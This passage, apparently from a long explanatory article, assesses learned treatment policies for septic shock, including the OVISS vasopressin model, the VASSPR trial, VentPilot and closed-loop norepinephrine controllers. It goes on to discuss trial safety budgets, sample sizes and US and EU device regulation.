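|---|---|---|
| Patients given or recommended vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median SOFA at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start | 3.6 | 2.5 |

In the MIMIC-IV records, the policy started vasopressin later than doctors did, after a median of five hours instead of four. The two medians describe different groups of patients, which limits what the one-hour difference shows about timing. The policy differed from practice mainly by giving the drug to many more patients, at lower norepinephrine doses.

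Patients whose treatment matched the policy had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the outside patients died. If the ratio applied to overall mortality and reflected a real treatment effect, mortality would fall to about 36%. Their odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were about half as high for patients whose treatment matched the policy, and their odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

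Kalimouttou and colleagues tested this result more thoroughly than most teams, and it proved fragile. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, with equal weights for the reward components, or with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. The E-value was 1.46, so a moderately strong unrecorded factor could explain the result. For example, the records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. Among patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and the doctor gave it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour, so few patients received exactly the treatment under study.

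The policy also outperformed three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol per litre or norepinephrine exceeds 0.7. But the policy usually starts vasopressin at a much lower norepinephrine dose, so a fairer comparison would be a simple rule that starts it when norepinephrine reaches about 0.2. If that rule did as well, hospitals would not need a learned policy.

Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin-type drugs already gave reason to doubt such a large benefit. Their pooled relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, according to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors who read AI studies. The OVISS result corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.88, at the favorable edge of that interval. However, the earlier trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS concerned when to start it. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose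 of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the VASST trial hinted at better survival when patients were on lower norepinephrine doses.

Some reports treated the association between earlier vasopressin and lower mortality as an effect. CHEST Physician, for example, ran the headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care doctor quoted in the article, was more careful and said that OVISS did not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

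### A randomized trial of the timing

The VASSPR trial has since tested the simpler idea that doctors should start vasopressin earlier. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho would alternate each month between two strategies. Staff would start vasopressin either when other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg per kilogram per minute of norepinephrine or when they reached 0.4. Doctors could depart from either strategy for an individual patient.

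HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports results for 3,959 patients. Within 28 days, 31.8% died under the early vasopressin strategy and 33.0% under the later one. Both groups had a median of 29 days without kidney replacement therapy, in contrast to the large kidney benefit in OVISS. Europa Press reported that early vasopressin didn't shorten hospital stays either.

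VASSPR tested a change in dose similar to the OVISS policy's, though not the policy itself. The early strategy lowered the median norepinephrine dose before vasopressin from 0.34 to 0.14, while the policy lowered it from 0.37 to 0.20. But the early strategy changed fewer patients' treatment. Among the patients most likely to be affected, 68.0% received vasopressin under the early strategy and 42.7% under the later one, a gap of 25 percentage points, compared with 56 points between the OVISS policy and doctors.

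A rough 95% interval for the difference in mortality in VASSPR runs from about 4 percentage points lower to 2 points higher, assuming patients' outcomes are independent. If the OVISS benefit of about 5 points scaled in proportion to the number of patients whose treatment changed, the expected reduction in VASSPR would be about 2 points, which is within that interval. The trial is therefore evidence against a large general benefit from earlier vasopressin, but an individualized rule could still help some patients.

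Vasopressin's harms remain uncertain. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25. Among patients treated against the protocol, atrial fibrillation developed in nine of the 19 who received vasopressin early (47.4%) and five of the 38 whose doctors withheld it too long (13.2%). The groups were small and not randomized, so they cannot establish that early vasopressin caused the difference, but the difference is a good reason to measure heart rhythm in any trial of an early-start policy.

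The OVISS researchers plan to introduce their model in hospitals, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. The most informative trial would compare the model with both a fixed early threshold and usual care. A comparison with usual care alone could not show whether a benefit came from the model's individual recommendations or from giving more vasopressin. A pilot at the Cleveland Clinic is developing a way to run such trials. *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes the pilot's plan to have decision-support software in the hospital record randomly assign 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. Its first aim is to find out whether the software can make the two groups' treatment differ.

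### VentPilot

VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, raises the same question about association and effect. Lee and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. The system uses offline reinforcement learning and accounts for intensive-care doctors' preferences. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, the researchers developed VentPilot with records of 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 others at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

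Patients whose treatment was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. The researchers weighted patients to make the groups more comparable, but nobody assigned treatment according to VentPilot. As with the AI Clinician, agreement with the policy may be more common in patients who are doing well. Fitted Q-evaluation also favored VentPilot, but it relies on the same kind of records and estimates the study's reward rather than ventilator-free days.

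An unrecorded difference between patients could produce a gap of this size. Suppose patients with a strong cough average 20 ventilator-free days and those with a weak cough average 10, regardless of their ventilator settings. If 65% of the patients whose treatment matched the policy have a strong cough, compared with 35% of the others, the groups average 16.5 and 13.5 days. The policy appears to add three ventilator-free days even though it has no effect. A randomized trial would balance cough strength between the groups on average, even if nobody measured it.

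### Software that controls the pump

Closed-loop controllers provide better evidence that software can reduce hypotension. They read blood pressure continuously and adjust a norepinephrine pump to hold it near a target doctors choose. They follow engineered rules instead of a policy learned from patient outcomes.

| Trial | Patients | Main result with the controller | Main result with manual control | Patient outcomes |
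|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merouani and colleagues (2008) | 39 with septic shock | 28.5 hours until norepinephrine stopped | 57.5 hours | No significant difference in 28-day survival |
| Joosten and colleagues (2021) | 38 having surgery | MAP more than 10% below the patient's usual level for 1.2% of the time | 21.5% | Minor complications in 42% and 58%, not a significant difference |
| Desebbe and colleagues (2022) | 40 in intensive care after heart surgery | MAP below 65 for 1.4% of the time | 12.5% | Observed for two hours only |

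The two later trials show a large reduction in hypotension, but none of the three was big enough to detect a realistic difference in deaths. Desebbe and colleagues' result amounts to about 13 fewer minutes of hypotension over two hours, and it is unknown whether that helps patients. Joosten and colleagues also used software to suggest small doses of fluid, so the reduction in their trial may not be due entirely to the controller.

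The controllers' advantage comes largely from speed. In Desebbe and colleagues' trial, the software changed the infusion rate hundreds of times in two hours, while nurses changed it about a dozen times. A policy that makes one recommendation every four hours can't respond as quickly, however well it has learned. Festor and colleagues note that doctors usually set a blood-pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose. A learned policy could similarly recommend the target, the fluid or the time to add vasopressin, while a nurse or a controller makes the minute-to-minute changes. The hypotension limit would then apply to the policy and the controller together, and a trial would have to test the combination.

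### Carrying the budget into a trial

The safety measure in a trial should match the safety constraint used in training. If the constraint limited time with a MAP below 65 to two four-hour steps, the trial should use the original monitor readings to measure hours below 65 in both groups, with a limit of eight hours per patient over three days. The trial should also record norepinephrine exposure and the harms of too much vasopressor, such as abnormal heart rhythms and poor blood flow to the fingers or bowel.

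Early deaths can make a policy look safer in a trial, just as they can in training. Counting every hour after a death as hypotensive corrects this but changes the meaning of the budget. If 10% of patients died halfway through the three days, the rule would add 3.6 hours to the average hypotensive time per patient. Peltan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving patients who died by day 28 a score of −1 for days without kidney replacement therapy, below any survivor's score.

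The team can also use a budget as a stopping rule. Suppose they have agreed that at most 5% of patients may spend more than 16 hours below 65. An independent safety board could pause the trial if this happens to 11 or more of the first 100 patients treated with the policy. The chance of a pause would be about 1% if the true rate were 5%, and about 90% if it were 15%. The board can repeat the check for later groups of 100, although each check adds to the risk of a false alarm.

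The board also needs to see the comparison group's results, because usual care may exceed the limit of eight hypotensive hours too if patients are sicker than expected. If the average were 9.5 hours under the policy and 11 under usual care, stopping the trial could leave patients worse off. A sensible rule is to pause the trial automatically after an unexpected number of prolonged episodes, then decide whether to resume after comparing the groups and reviewing the cases.

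VASSPR's safety board met every six months, and its single planned analysis for early benefit used the Haybittle-Peto rule, which requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early. These arrangements are reasonable for two strategies already in common use. Six months between meetings is too long for a new policy, because a software fault could affect every patient from the first day. VASSPR enrolled about 220 patients a month on average, or roughly 1,300 between meetings. Reviews should be scheduled by the number of patients treated, and staff need the power to switch the policy off immediately.

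For every decision, the team should record the recommendation, the dose given and the reason for any override. The override rate alone is hard to interpret. In the earlier calculation, doctors stopped 301 of 1,000 recommendations, but 284 of the stopped recommendations were safe. A falling rate could mean that the recommendations have improved or that tired doctors have stopped checking them. Independent reviewers should therefore judge a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as overrides.

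The main analysis must count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, however often the doctor overrode the policy. Comparing only patients whose doctors followed the advice would bring back the problem with OVISS and VentPilot.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose usual care averages eight hours of hypotension per patient with a standard deviation of 10 hours, and a team hopes to reduce the average by 20%, to 6.4. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

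$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times7.84\times10^2}{1.6^2}\approx 613$$

patients, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the expected difference. If overrides remove 29% of the effect, the difference shrinks to about 1.14 hours, and the number of patients doubles. The table compares these figures with the numbers needed to detect a difference in deaths.

| Difference to detect | Patients per group |
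|---|---|
| Hypotension falls from 8 to 6.4 hours | About 610 |
| The same policy, with overrides removing 29% of the effect | About 1,220 |
| Deaths fall from 33.0% to 27.6% | About 1,130 |
| Deaths fall from 33% to 31% | About 8,500 |

The third row uses the 5.4-point reduction that Peltan and colleagues planned to detect in VASSPR. They estimated that they would need about 2,050 patients in total, close to the 2,260 from this simpler calculation. A reduction that large is an optimistic assumption, and VASSPR found a difference of 1.2 points.

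A trial with 1,220 patients per group could show that a policy reduces hypotension but leave its effect on survival unclear. The 95% interval for the difference in mortality would extend almost 4 percentage points either side of the estimate, so even if the same proportion of patients died in both groups, the trial could not rule out a 3-point increase under the policy. Trials of blood-pressure targets have shown that higher pressure does not guarantee fewer deaths, so the safety board should monitor mortality separately.

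Randomizing individual patients can also weaken the comparison, because doctors who see the policy's advice for one patient may apply it to the next. Assigning whole hospitals avoids some of this but requires more patients, since patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 45 patients in a hospital each month and VASSPR's assumed correlation of 0.003, the required number is multiplied by $1+44\times0.003$, an increase of about 13%. Treatment habits may differ between hospitals more than death rates do, and if the correlation for hypotension were 0.05, the required number would be multiplied by 3.2. Switching each hospital between strategies, as VASSPR did, avoids much of this increase because each hospital serves as its own comparison.

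### Device rules in the United States and Europe

US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for that review. Software that analyzes signals from a monitor may fail another condition.

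A policy that recommends norepinephrine doses for a patient in shock would therefore almost certainly count as a device in the United States. A trial that could put patients at serious risk would also need the FDA's permission to start. Festor and colleagues' eye-tracking results support a strict reading of the exemption, because even without time pressure, the doctors in the study did not pay more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

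The European Union classifies medical software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so a dosing policy would probably be in class III. An independent organization called a notified body has to assess such a device before its maker can sell it. The European Commission proposed easing the classification of medical software in December 2025.

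The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also treats AI in devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk. It requires a design that lets people override or stop the system and helps them avoid relying on it too much. An override button alone would not meet that requirement. In the simulation, doctors could stop any recommendation, but they let 17% of the unsafe ones through.
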